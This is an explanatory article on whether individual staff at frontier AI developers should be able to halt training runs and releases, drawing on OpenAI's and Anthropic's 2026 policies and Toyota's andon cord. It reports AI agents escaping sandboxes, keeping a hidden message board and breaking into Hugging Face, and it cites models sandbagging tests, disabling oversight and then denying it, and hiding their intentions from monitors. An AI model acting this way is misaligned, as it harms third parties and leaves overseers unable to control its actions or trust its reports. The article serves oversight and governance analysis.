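# Stop-the-line authority for individual staff at frontier AI developers

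## What stop-the-line authority is

Stop-the-line authority is the power of an individual employee to halt work immediately on safety grounds, without a superior's prior agreement. The name comes from car assembly lines, where a worker who notices a defect can cause the line to stop. Oil and construction companies give their staff a similar power, called stop-work authority. Since 2023 a few researchers have asked whether staff should have the same power at frontier AI developers, the companies that train and release AI models at or near the highest level of capability. The strongest form of the proposal would let any researcher or engineer, however junior, halt the training of a model, shut down AI systems already in use inside the company, or hold back a launch.

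An engineer on the night shift might be monitoring a model as it trains on programming tasks in a closed environment that should have no route to the internet. At three in the morning, the network log shows requests going to an address the engineer does not recognise. The cause may be a wrongly configured server, or the model may have found a way out. The engineer's manager is asleep, the work occupies thousands of expensive chips, and the training process may be rewarding whatever the model is doing. Stop-the-line authority lets the engineer stop the training before waking somebody up, instead of sending a message and waiting.

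*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) recounts a series of incidents between May and July 2026 involving AI systems in OpenAI's internal training and cybersecurity tests. The AI systems got past network restrictions, passed messages between runs that should have stayed separate, and compromised parts of OpenAI's systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Engineers had seen some of the unauthorised traffic in May but grasped its wider significance only after an audit in July. A right to halt the work does little for engineers who do not yet know they have a reason to use it, and this is true of every version of the proposal.

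### Terms from AI development

A training run is the continuous computation, lasting hours to months, that produces or modifies a model. The model is a large set of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts a little at a time. In the early phase, pre-training, the model learns to predict text. Later phases often use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a program scores the attempts, and training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. During reinforcement learning the model may write and run code, sometimes with access to files and other tools, so a hazard can arise long before anyone outside the company uses the model.

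The developer periodically saves a checkpoint, a copy of the model's state from which a halted run can resume. Developers also run evaluations, tests of what a model can do and how it behaves, and can do so before the model is finished. In *Priorities for the UK Foundation Models Taskforce*, the AI safety company Conjecture proposed evaluating the checkpoints and continuing the run only after the model passes. Conjecture cautions that a pass is weak evidence, because evaluators cannot know which capabilities their prompts missed.

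An agent is an AI system that plans and carries out complex tasks with little human involvement. *The Law of Stop* (2026), by the legal scholar Oren Perez, separates an agent into a model and a conventional program. The model only produces output, such as a request to send an email, while the program has access to the email account and sends the email. Internal deployment is the use of a model by the company's own staff and systems, and release means making it available to people outside the company.

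### What a stop interrupts, and what remains afterwards

Pausing a single training run is technically simple, according to Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, a set of proposals for a hypothetical US government project to build AI that matches or exceeds people in all cognitive areas. She expects the delay to come from getting permission. When the run resumes, the developer has lost any computation done since the last checkpoint and the hours the chips sat idle. Pausing does not undo anything the model has already done outside its environment.

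Stopping an agent means stopping the program around the model, and Perez thinks ordinary measures can do that, such as revoking a digital key, closing an account or cutting a connection. But one agent's work may run through several services, so stopping it at one leaves it running at the others. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that staff at OpenAI rebuilt the service the agents had been using and wiped their message board, but the agents built another within days of the evaluations restarting. Stopping an agent also does not restore a file it has deleted. Similarly, a company can withdraw a model from its staff in minutes, but the code the model wrote last month remains in the company's software.

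The effects of stopping a release depend mostly on timing. Stopping before launch delays the release, which has commercial costs but causes no technical problems. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) lists what a developer can still do after launch if it serves the model through its own interface: block particular users, limit how often people can use the model, remove features, forbid certain uses, or shut the model down. The paper warns that interruptions may harm customers in safety-critical work, and recommends that developers and customers arrange fallback systems in advance. Service can be restored after a shutdown. On 12 June 2026, Anthropic withdrew two models from all users because a US government order had barred foreign nationals from using them and it could not sort users by nationality. According to Perez, worldwide access to the public model returned on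 1 July.

These remedies are largely unavailable once the developer has published the weights, since anyone may then hold a copy. Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that control over an irreversible decision is meaningful only if someone can prevent or constrain the decision beforehand. Stop-the-line authority is of little use against the release of weights unless someone exercises it before the files go out.

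### Five powers that people confuse

"Our staff can stop a run" might describe any of five arrangements, and only one of them is stop-the-line authority.

Stop-the-line authority is the power to halt work before anyone has judged whether there is good reason to. The first short stop, which an engineer can make before any review, is the initial halt. An extended halt continues after review and needs the approval of someone more senior, who may instead decide on an override and let the work resume. Hastings-Woodhouse would give junior technical staff only the power to make an initial halt, so her proposal is much more modest than the phrase "anyone can stop the project" suggests.

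Withholding consent works the other way round. A hold point is a step fixed in advance at which work may not continue until named people have confirmed that it is safe. Rosenbacke and colleagues give the example of a rocket launch, in which every station answers in turn and a single "no-go" holds the rocket. If everybody keeps quiet at a hold point, the work waits, whereas a training run carries on until someone halts it. Hold points therefore protect against inattention and timidity better than a power to halt does, but they are no help to an engineer who sees something at three in the morning with the next one two weeks away. (Hastings-Woodhouse calls her hold points "checkpoints". They fall before and after pre-training, before internal deployment and before each grant of wider permissions, and have nothing to do with saved copies of a model.)

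An employee may also be free to recommend a halt. Perez notes that at California refineries, any employee may recommend a shutdown, while the qualified operator may order one. Hastings-Woodhouse considers a similar arrangement for AI, because a project might fear that insiders would fake safety concerns to sabotage it. Staff would submit pause requests, which an internal compliance or risk team would have to review within a short period. She leaves open whether that would be quick enough, which depends on how fast people could lose control of an AI system. Since nobody can yet rule out that this could happen within hours or minutes, she considers letting any staff member order an immediate pause the most cautious policy, despite some risk of sabotage.

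The right to refuse one's own task is narrower than stop-the-line authority. In *Whirlpool Corporation v. Marshall* (1980), the US Supreme Court upheld workers' right to refuse work without penalty if they reasonably fear death or serious injury. Hastings-Woodhouse points out that such a right would let individual contractors decline their own duties but would not halt the project. At an AI developer, a colleague can start a job that an engineer refuses to start, and a run already under way may not need the engineer. The legal standard also suits AI development poorly, because the people threatened by a dangerous model are mostly not the staff working on it.

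Reporting to an outside body, such as a regulator or a legislature, may bring in people with power over the company, but the run continues while they read the report. Rosenbacke and colleagues judge that, at most laboratories today, an outsider can ask, warn or publish but cannot stop anything. They also do not count a recommendation, a request for delay or a published concern as an ability to stop. That standard is strict, but it separates the ability to complain from the ability to stop, which matters because a company could give its staff excellent channels for complaint and still leave the night-shift engineer unable to halt the run.

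### Perez's four questions

Perez, writing about law, complains that legislators treat stopping an AI system as a matter of equipment. The European Union's AI Act requires that people be able to interrupt high-risk AI systems through a "stop" button or something similar, but does not specify who may order the stop or on what evidence. He proposes four questions to ask of any such arrangement, and they apply equally to a company's internal rules and to a statute.

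- What can be stopped? This covers the technical means, where and how quickly they work, and whether the stop itself does damage.
- Who may stop it? The answer includes the conditions, and whose objections the person may disregard.
- On what evidence? There has to be some signal that suffices to justify a stop.
- Whose knowledge counts? People may disagree about the danger, and an arrangement needs to settle whose judgement can start a stop, confirm it or contest it.

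His simplest case is the red button beside an escalator. The machine can stop at once, anyone may press the button, the sight of a trapped passenger is enough evidence, and recognising one takes no expertise. Good answers to all four questions make a stop possible but do not ensure that anyone will act. In February 2026, riders at a station in Somerville, Massachusetts, walked past a man caught in an escalator for more than twenty minutes before a transit employee stopped it, and he died ten days later.

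The first question is easy for the night-shift engineer, provided the model has left nothing running outside its environment. The second is a matter of company policy. The third and fourth are hard. Is a strange line in a log enough, or must the engineer first show that the model caused it? And does the judgement of the one person on duty outweigh that of the absent team, which built the environment and may know that this log is often misleading? Unlike an escalator, an AI system can also corrupt the evidence. Perez cites experiments in which models deliberately did badly on capability tests, or disabled oversight mechanisms and then denied it. He cautions that the situations were artificial, the models often suspected a test, and nobody knows how common such behaviour is in ordinary use.

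Perez ranks stops by difficulty, from the escalator to the chemical plant, where an abrupt shutdown can cause the leak it was meant to prevent, then the railway, where one halted train holds up others, and finally the AI agent, which may act against the stop. A training run does not fit one place on this scale. Pausing one is about as harmless as stopping an escalator, but the hazard may be visible only to a few specialists, and a reinforcement learning run whose model has reached outside systems begins to resemble the agent. The best argument for letting one person pause a run is that pausing does little harm, though the difficulty of seeing the hazard is the main reason to doubt that the person will get it right.

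### How the proposal developed

The idea surfaced in a comment on LessWrong, an internet forum with a long-standing interest in AI safety. In March 2023 a writer under the name Raemon published *Carefully Bootstrapped Alignment is organizationally hard* there. The post examined a plan in which developers use weaker AI systems to help make stronger ones safe, one generation at a time. Raemon argued that the plan works only if an indefinite pause is a real possibility at every step, and that everyone with any power in the company, including engineers, must treat being ready to stop as one of their main jobs. He expected this to be difficult because projects have momentum, idle staff need direction, and researchers who dislike a pause can take their skills to another company.

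Raemon had described an attitude. A reader replied that some industries let any employee stop unsafe work, and wondered whether leading AI laboratories could do something similar, which would turn the attitude into a power that a company could write down and assign. The answer was sympathetic but described the idea as several steps away. A guideline by the German research institute Fraunhofer IAIS also came up in the exchange. It would have developers document which people or roles carry out a shutdown.

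Six months later, O'Brien and his co-authors at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy used the factory model in a formal proposal, *Deployment corrections*. It cites the andon cord, the rope that Toyota's assembly workers pull, as an example of shared authority to shut something down. It also mentions that Amazon lets customer-service agents withdraw a product from sale after reports of defects. The proposal covers models already released to customers, and they declined to recommend how an AI developer should divide the authority to shut down a model.

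In 2025, Hastings-Woodhouse proposed applying this authority to training runs and explicitly giving it to low-level technical staff, because they may be the first to learn of an imminent threat. She calls wide authority to raise safety concerns common and effective in high-stakes work. She supports this with evidence from aviation, Toyota and stop-work programmes, but none from an AI developer.

Two papers appeared in October 2026, after the incident at OpenAI. Perez's paper is more about public law than company rules. Rosenbacke and colleagues want each developer to state publicly who inside it can stop a training run, a deployment or a running agent. They also want it to show that someone has used or tested the stop under independent observation, or admit that nobody has. Their scheme gives a stop authority to a supervisor, so they do not go as far as Hastings-Woodhouse. They invoke the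 andon cord for the protection it gives the worker who pulls it.

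## Who can halt a training run or a release at AI developers today

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the chief executive or a designee decides whether to release a model after advisers make a recommendation. The board of directors may reverse the decision, and ordinary staff may raise concerns. The framework covers AI capabilities that could kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Since August 2026, OpenAI has also had a rule for pausing work after an automated alarm, which is closer to stop-the-line authority than anything in the framework.

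### How OpenAI decides on a release

Before a release, OpenAI staff test the model and send the results to the Safety Advisory Group, which is made up of leaders from across the company. The group judges whether the model has reached High or Critical capability in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, or AI self-improvement, and reviews the planned safeguards. It can then recommend the release, ask for more tests, or recommend stronger safeguards or different conditions.

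OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group has little independence from the executives it advises. Those executives appoint its members for one-year terms and choose its chair, who makes the final decision within the group. They may reject its recommendation or decide without its participation. OpenAI says the group cannot "filibuster", meaning it cannot block a release by delaying its advice. Unlike a "no-go" at a rocket launch, an objection from the group does not stop anything unless the chief executive agrees with it.

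OpenAI's board has more power. Its Safety and Security Committee may demand reports from executives and review their decisions, and the board may reverse a decision or require a different one. *An update on our safety & security practices* (OpenAI, 2024) gave the committee, "along with the full board", authority to delay a release until the company has dealt with safety concerns. This wording leaves it unclear whether the committee can delay a release without the rest of the board. Directors briefed before a launch have time to object, but they depend on the executives for the briefing and are badly placed to catch a training run that goes wrong overnight.

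OpenAI's framework has no provision for an employee to halt a training run or a release. An employee who thinks the company is violating the framework can report it, and OpenAI promises to track and investigate such reports. Employees can also request a summary of a model's test results and of the advisory group's recommendation, with some limits for sensitive information, so they at least have something specific to object to.

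OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to comply with Californian and European law. The framework lists "employee escalation" as one way to detect an incident, alongside automated monitoring, user complaints and notices from regulators or the press. Response teams then investigate the incident and contain it if necessary. The night-shift engineer who sees strange requests in a network log could therefore start a process that ends with someone else stopping the run. A separate incident response plan governs the details and may give the responders more definite powers than the two frameworks describe.

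Under the *Preparedness Framework*, if a risk develops quickly, the advisory group can handle a report urgently, and its chair should coordinate an immediate reaction with the executives. At night, this means waking several people in turn. The 2025 version lowered the priority of safety drills in favour of continuous red-teaming, in which people or models attack the company's own systems to find weaknesses. Red-teaming can reveal that a model can escape from its environment, but a drill would show whether the engineer on duty knows whom to call and whether the person who answers is willing to stop the run.

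In August 2026, OpenAI said it was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. The *Financial Times* had reported that OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team in July, but the company says the team remains, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI preparedness team*.

By November, OpenAI required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal deployment, and another before release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes both of these hold points. The advisory group "may" take part in the company's determinations and the board committee "may" oversee them, so it is hard to tell how often either does.

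### Who noticed what during the Hugging Face incident

All of these procedures begin when somebody notices a problem. During the incident that ended with OpenAI's agents breaking into Hugging Face, people noticed parts of what was happening at very different times.

The agents had been cooperating for months before the attack, leaving each other notes on a message board that OpenAI's employees did not know about. Company staff described this at the Black Hat security conference on 5 August, according to *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026). Engineers had seen some of the unauthorised traffic in May but did not recognise its wider significance.

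The attack took place from Saturday 11 July to Monday 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it publicly on 16 July. Four days later, on 20 July, OpenAI concluded that its own agents had probably carried it out and moved to contain them, according to the company's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026). It was not clear what the engineers had seen in May until an audit in July.

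Individual authority to halt a run might have made a difference in May, when engineers had some of the evidence. It would probably have needed a low threshold, such as a rule that anyone may stop a run when a closed environment produces traffic they cannot explain.

In July the problem was that nobody was monitoring the right runs. OpenAI acknowledges in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had concentrated its monitoring on internal deployments and frontier reinforcement learning runs, and had not covered every run in which a model used tools. Clem Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, told Forlini that closely monitoring agents' logs was elementary. Experts estimate that the computing OpenAI used to investigate the attack cost between $4 million and $15 million, which gives a rough idea of what a missed stop can cost, excluding the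 damage to the victim.

### The promise to halt at the Critical level

The *Preparedness Framework* has one provision that resembles an automatic stop. If a model reaches the Critical level, OpenAI must stop developing it until the company has specified safeguards adequate to that level. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target given only a general goal.

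Several outside experts thought that the Hugging Face attack met this description, including Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode AI, and Tyler Johnson, founder of the watchdog Midas Project (Nolan, 2026, *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has...*). Johnson conceded that the wording was open to dispute. The description requires exploits "of all severity levels", and the flaws used at Hugging Face may not have been among the most severe. OpenAI did not answer Nolan's questions about the threshold, but said it was reviewing the incident with outside advisers, under the oversight of the board's safety committee.

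A few weeks later, on 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out a Critical level of cyber capability in Astra, an unreleased model that it said had played no part in the attack. The company slowed Astra's development and paused only the internal activities that did not meet stricter security requirements, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI formally placed the model at the Critical level on 1 September, in *Path to Astra*.

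OpenAI can argue that it kept its promise, since the framework requires a halt only until the company has specified adequate safeguards. But OpenAI itself decided when Astra had reached the threshold, which safeguards were adequate, and how much of the work to halt. Under the framework, OpenAI may also relax its safeguards if a rival releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable protection, provided the change does not meaningfully raise the overall risk. It must announce the change and remain more protective than the rival.

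In a similar dispute in February, Johnson's group claimed that OpenAI had skipped safeguards that its framework required for GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI replied that the requirement applied only to models capable of working independently for long periods. Both sides were interpreting the same published text, and OpenAI's reading prevailed because nobody outside the company could halt the work. An OpenAI engineer who agreed with the critics would have had the right to report a violation, but the framework also gave them no right to act on it.

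### OpenAI's 30-minute rule

On 18 August OpenAI announced a rule that makes doubt a sufficient reason to stop. It works in four steps:

1. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token, the word or piece of a word that the model produces. They pass possible problems to larger automated investigators.
2. The investigators examine the model's use of tools, whatever reasoning is available and the full sequence of events. They look for unauthorised access, data theft, destructive behaviour and attempts to defeat safeguards.
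3. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after the system has surfaced concerning activity. A likely violation of a critical security boundary produces an alert of the highest priority, which pages the safety, security and research teams.
4. The teams then have 30 minutes to determine conclusively that the alert is false. If they cannot, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

The two half-hours are separate, so if both run their full length, an hour passes between detection and the pause. This is in addition to the time the model was active before the system detected it.

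In August, OpenAI announced that the monitoring was mandatory for all reinforcement learning and evaluations involving tool use by models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, which it had released that summer. For Astra, the company extended the requirement to all inference with tools, meaning any use of tools while the model is running to produce output, whether or not it is being trained. By October, OpenAI was also monitoring its staff's use of Codex, its programming agent, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. The August rule does not cover pre-training without tools or the decision to release a model.

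OpenAI estimates that monitoring requires additional compute equal to roughly 20% of the inference compute being monitored, though this varies widely between workloads. Monitoring's share of the company's total compute is far smaller, because the total also includes unmonitored work and the computation that updates model weights. Monitoring is still a large, permanent expense, which OpenAI incurs even if no one ever pauses a run.

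There is some evidence that the monitoring part works. OpenAI replayed the recorded activity from the Hugging Face incident with the new system in place. The system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents had left their closed environment, and more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face. If the teams had used their full half-hour and then paused the activity, they would still have acted more than a day before the break-in. This result calls for some caution because OpenAI ran the test itself, on an incident it had already studied in detail.

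A real case followed in September, when a model in training reached the live internet. The system flagged the breach within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, while the run was still going. By comparison, about two months passed between the first sightings in May and the July audit. The September case shows that a person can start reviewing an alert quickly, but it is weaker evidence that the teams would halt a run they had failed to clear, as the last step requires.

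#### What the rule shares with a worker's cord

Like a worker's cord, the rule does not require anyone to prove a hazard before work stops. If the teams are still uncertain at the end of the half-hour, the rule favours pausing. This answers two of Perez's questions, about evidence and about whose knowledge counts. A likely violation flagged by the monitor starts the process, and the teams can end it only by showing that the alert was false. The published rule also mentions no need for an executive's approval. This is a real improvement for an engineer on the night shift, who might otherwise have to wake a manager and persuade them.

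The greatest difference is who can start the process. A worker with a cord can act on what they have seen, but at OpenAI the 30-minute clock starts only when the monitor issues its most serious kind of alert. If the engineer sees strange requests that the monitor has missed or ranked as minor, the rule does not apply, and the engineer can only report a concern.

This weakness may grow, because OpenAI has found that models become harder to monitor as they become more capable, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). The investigators rely partly on the model's written reasoning, and research at Anthropic and elsewhere has found that this reasoning does not always reflect what the model is doing. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, told reporters that the company knew of the problem and had designed its training to reduce the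 chance that models learn to hide their intentions. People are not obviously better than the monitors at spotting a deceptive model, but they make different mistakes, so letting them start the clock too would catch some of what the monitors miss.

The rule also gives the power to pause to teams, whereas stop-the-line authority would give it to an individual. OpenAI did not say in its announcement what happens if the security team wants to pause and the research team is sure the alert is false. The researchers probably understand the environment best, but they also have the most to lose from an interruption. The arrangement would be close to an initial halt if any one of the three teams could pause the run alone, but if all three must agree, one reluctant team could keep it going.

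Under the rule, a person still has to stop the run once thirty minutes have passed, and may have to do so against colleagues' wishes. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, described the rule as an automatic pause, but Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* is closer to the company's own wording, in which the teams are "expected to pause".

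### Anthropic's automatic block

Anthropic has built a monitor that scans a model's actions in real time and blocks anything that looks like an attempt to escape from the test environment or exploit it. The monitor then ends the task before alerting a person. Nolan calls it similar to OpenAI's system, but OpenAI has people decide whether to pause a training run, which is more expensive than ending one task. Ending one task among many loses little work if the alarm is false, so it is easier to leave that decision to a program.

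Neither system gives individual staff a way to call a halt. Anthropic's program could stop a suspicious action within moments, while the night-shift engineer would first have to read and understand the log. But the engineer might notice something the program cannot, such as a pattern across many tasks that each look harmless.

Anthropic had promised in its company policy to pause development if it discovered certain capabilities, but it softened this language in February 2026 (Axios, *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks*, 2026). Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (February 2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. This exception weakens the promise most in a close race, when the temptation to continue is greatest. Even so, Anthropic halted or delayed major work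 twice in the following ten months.

### The halts of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic stopped or postponed work on safety grounds at least seven times between July and November:

- In July, immediately after the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI paused the use of frontier models in its research clusters wherever a run could execute code or use tools with access to the internet. It restored a limited way of running code fairly quickly, then examined each workload before letting it resume.
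- On 7 August OpenAI paused the work on Astra that fell short of its new security requirements. A significant number of these workloads were still waiting eleven days later, and the company moved safety and alignment research to the secure environments first.
- On 18 August OpenAI disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. It also kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold, and started it on 28 August, according to OpenAI.
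- At the end of August Anthropic disclosed that it had paused training of unreleased models for several weeks. This followed two incidents reported in late July, in one of which its model Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during a test by the UK AI Security Institute.
- In September OpenAI suspended the training and evaluation of its most capable models. The Press Trust of India (September 2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, traced this to an incident on 20 September, after which OpenAI had stopped the affected run. It appears to be the same incident that the new monitor flagged within 15 minutes.
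- Later that month OpenAI shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. In internal tests the model had not reliably stayed within the limits of what it was authorised to do, as Reuters (September 2026) reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. In November OpenAI confirmed that it was holding the model back.
- On 30 November Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced that the company had delayed the pre-training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes his explanation that no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic wanted time to protect the model's weights better and to improve its alignment, meaning how reliably the model behaves as its developers intend.

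Both companies used "we" when they announced these decisions. Pachocki explained OpenAI's August pause to reporters, and Sam Altman, the chief executive, defended it in a post that the consultancy SmarterX quotes. He wrote that the company had always said it would act if capabilities outstripped safety. Amodei wrote of the November delay that "we recently decided" on a higher standard. None of them said who had given the order, or whether anyone lower down had asked for it. Senior leaders presumably ordered the halts that lasted for weeks and affected a company's main product. OpenAI's decision to stop a run in September is the most likely to have been made by operational staff, but the public accounts do not identify who made it.

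This list is weak evidence that AI developers are already good at stopping. According to Forlini, the August pause was the first time OpenAI had paused any part of its development over safety concerns, and it came after a model had attacked another company. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded a non-profit that works on AI standards, told Nolan that the pauses were a good first step but objected that they were ad hoc. He wanted slowdowns that outsiders could predict and verify.

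The halts do weaken one argument against giving staff the power to make short stops, that competition makes any interruption too damaging. Amodei called a six-week delay very substantial in a race where the leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. OpenAI said that its own suspension put it at a competitive disadvantage, and that it did not know whether other laboratories applied comparable standards. Both companies accepted far greater setbacks than an engineer would cause by pausing a run for an hour and resuming from the last checkpoint. An executive who chooses such a halt may still object when a junior employee imposes a much less disruptive one.

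Anthropic also plans to wait 14 days before it uses a new model to help improve later ones, according to Gangwar (2026) in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks*. UA.News' *Anthropic delays AI model training by six weeks* describes the wait as a trial and adds that the company held back the full internal deployment of an advanced model for more testing and better monitoring. Like a hold point, the 14-day wait gives staff time to discover a problem, though they would still need a way to extend the wait if they found one on the thirteenth day.

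More than 1,100 people at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta signed "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter asking the US government to help build a mechanism for slowing frontier AI development if necessary. No single company would control the mechanism. Amodei and Pachocki also signed, and both their companies endorsed the letter within hours. Some in the industry credited it with the summer's training pauses. Such letters can shift a company's policy over weeks, but they don't help an individual engineer who is monitoring a training run.

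### Evaluators from outside the company

In September Amodei proposed that developers host embedded evaluators, people from independent organisations who would work inside the company. Anthropic committed to this, and Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same (ANI, *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development*, September 2026).

Amodei's proposals of 30 November would turn the commitment into law. According to Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, the evaluators would have access similar to an employee's and would judge whether the company's safety practices and risk controls were adequate. Government agencies or licensed organisations would conduct mandatory tests. Regulators could then block training, internal deployment or release if they found the risk unacceptable.

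Under these terms, evaluators would inspect the work and a regulator could stop it. This would be a considerable change, since evaluators' careers do not depend on the company and they may say what an employee would hesitate to say. They would also see internal evidence that outsiders currently learn about months later, if at all. But an evaluator who noticed the strange requests at three in the morning would, like the engineer, have to find someone with the authority to halt the run. Some proposals would give evaluators or staff that authority directly.

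## The Toyota cord: a call for help that can become a stop

When a worker pulls Toyota's cord, a team leader comes to help, and the line keeps moving while the two of them deal with the problem. Most pulls end without a stop, contrary to the popular story in which one pull stops the whole factory.

Toyota calls the underlying principle jidoka, which means stopping when something abnormal happens instead of passing the fault along. It goes back to an automatic loom Sakichi Toyoda invented, which stopped whenever a thread snapped. In *Marc Onetto on his experience with Jidoka at GE and Amazon*, Onetto (2017) recalls that when he was an executive in General Electric's medical equipment business, a week of training in Japan began with fifteen minutes in front of this loom. The loom detected broken threads mechanically, but on a car line many faults, such as a missing bolt, have to be spotted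 by the workers.

They signal a fault through the andon, a board of lights named after the Japanese word for lantern. Lean Blog's *Where Was Toyota’s First Andon Cord?* (2026), drawing on Toyota veteran Harada's account, places the first one on an engine machining line.

### What happens after a pull

Lean Blog (2007) quotes a BBC report about a Toyota worker named Laura, who noticed something wrong with a seatbelt fitting on a Camry. She pulled the cord, and five colleagues crowded round, saw why the fitting had not screwed in properly, and fixed it.

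Toyota described the procedure in a 1992 booklet, which Lean Blog's *What Toyota’s 1992 Booklet Says About Stopping the Line* (2026) quotes. Pulling the cord lights a numbered lamp on the andon board, and the supervisor hurries to the station with that number. Meanwhile, the line keeps moving to the next "fixed position", the point where every worker has finished one complete job on one car. If the problem hasn't been solved by then, the line stops.

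The time between the pull and the stop is about 5 to 30 seconds, according to Lean Blog's *No, One Toyota Worker Can't Stop the Whole Factory* (2026), which relies on *The Toyota Way Fieldbook* by Jeffrey Liker and David Meier. If the team leader and the worker fix the fault in that time, the leader pulls the cord again, the light returns to green and the line never stops. The delay also protects everyone else's work, because an immediate stop would interrupt dozens of people halfway through a task, and some of them would probably forget a step when they resumed.

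Even when the line does stop, the rest of the factory usually keeps working. The assembly line consists of long segments joined by turns, where a few cars wait as a buffer. These buffers hold no more than about ten minutes of work in total, but that is enough to keep a brief stop in one segment from spreading to the next. Toyota has added to the confusion about what the cord does. In 2021 a reader of Toyota UK Magazine pointed out that the magazine said every worker was allowed to stop production, while Toyota's Kentucky plant called its cord "more of an alert system".

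Accounts also differ on who decides to stop the line. In the booklet's version, the line stops unless somebody solves the problem first. Shook (2010), in *How to Change a Culture*, writes that it stops only after the team leader has decided to let it. His version deserves some weight because he helped Toyota train its first American employees. Practice may have varied between plants.

On either account, the Toyota cord, the most famous example of stop-the-line authority, falls slightly short of the definition because the worker cannot halt the line at once and a superior can cancel the stop. At least under the booklet's rule, though, the default favours the worker, since the line stops if the team leader never turns up. OpenAI's 30-minute rule has a similar default.

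### The restart and the search for a cause

A stopped segment takes time to get going again. Lean Blog compares the restart to cars at a traffic light, which move off one after another when the light turns green. Toyota sounds an alarm to signal the restart, and the workers then have to get back in step. A stop therefore loses somewhat more time than the minutes the line stands still, which is another reason to solve the problem before the line reaches the fixed position if possible.

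Fixing one seatbelt does not show why it was fitted wrongly, and the next car may have the same fault. Harada wrote that when there are no andon calls, team leaders should look into the causes of earlier ones. The usual method is to ask "why?" repeatedly until the answer is something the company can change. American trainees at Toyota told Shook that they wanted to take this habit home, because people at their old plant asked who had caused a problem instead of why it had happened.

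Onetto gives an example of where the questions can lead. After his trip to Japan, he installed a cord on a production line at General Electric and a lamp in his office that lit whenever someone pulled the cord. The next day, a warehouse operator pulled it because his instructions called for two bins of a part and he had only one, though the computer showed 500 parts in stock. A planner had forgotten to order more by hand. Planners ordered by hand because nobody trusted the automatic system, and nobody trusted it because its list of the product's parts had been out of date for five years. Onetto refused to restart the line until the responsible engineer committed to correcting the list. The problem was gone two hours later, and the correction itself had taken 15 minutes.

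This stop was much longer than a Toyota team leader would normally allow, and it needed a senior executive willing to keep the line stopped. A less patient executive would have found some parts and restarted the line within minutes without correcting the list.

### How often workers pull the cord, and who answers

The best figures from inside a plant come from New United Motor Manufacturing, or NUMMI, a factory in Fremont, California, that Toyota ran jointly with General Motors from 1984. Paul Adler, a management scholar, interviewed its managers, workers and union officials for *The 'Learning Bureaucracy'* (1992). Gary Convis, the plant's head of manufacturing, told him that workers on final assembly pulled the cord about 100 times a day, and that the line stood still for about 30 minutes per shift. That is roughly 6% of an eight-hour shift.

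Convis said that many pulls did not stop the line, and Lean Blog says that most do not, but neither gives a percentage. The NUMMI figures give a rough estimate of how long the stops lasted. With two shifts a day, the line lost about an hour over 100 pulls, an average of 36 seconds per pull. If only a third of the pulls stopped the line, the average stop lasted a little under two minutes.

The figures for Toyota's plant in Georgetown, Kentucky, are much higher but inconsistent. The BBC reported about 2,000 pulls a week in 2007. Gemba Academy, a training company, cites the plant's virtual tour for 5,000 pulls a day, or two and a half for every vehicle built. Workers also pull the cord for parts and other routine help, which the larger figure may include. In any case, pulling the cord is ordinary at Toyota, and a worker who does so attracts little attention.

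Answering that many calls takes a lot of people. In *Teams at NUMMI*, Adler (1996) found one team leader for every five to seven workers, and one group leader, the first level of management, for every four or five teams. Team leaders were hourly workers and union members who earned an extra 60 cents an hour. They were supposed to spend only about 40% of their time on the line, filling in for colleagues, which left them free to train people, improve the work and come when someone pulled the cord. A worker's job cycle lasted about a minute, and Shook describes the arrangement as management's promise that help would arrive within that minute.

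### The same workers under new management

NUMMI is the closest thing to a test of whether ordinary workers can handle this authority. GM had closed its Fremont plant, one of the worst in the company, in 1982. Absenteeism was 20% or more, over 700 grievances were outstanding, and according to Shook some workers sabotaged the cars. Toyota reopened the building two years later with the same union. By late 1985 NUMMI had hired 2,200 workers, and more than 95% of those in assembly had worked at the old plant.

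Some GM managers doubted that workers should have the right to stop the line. Toyota replied that it meant to give them "the obligation to stop it" whenever they found a problem.

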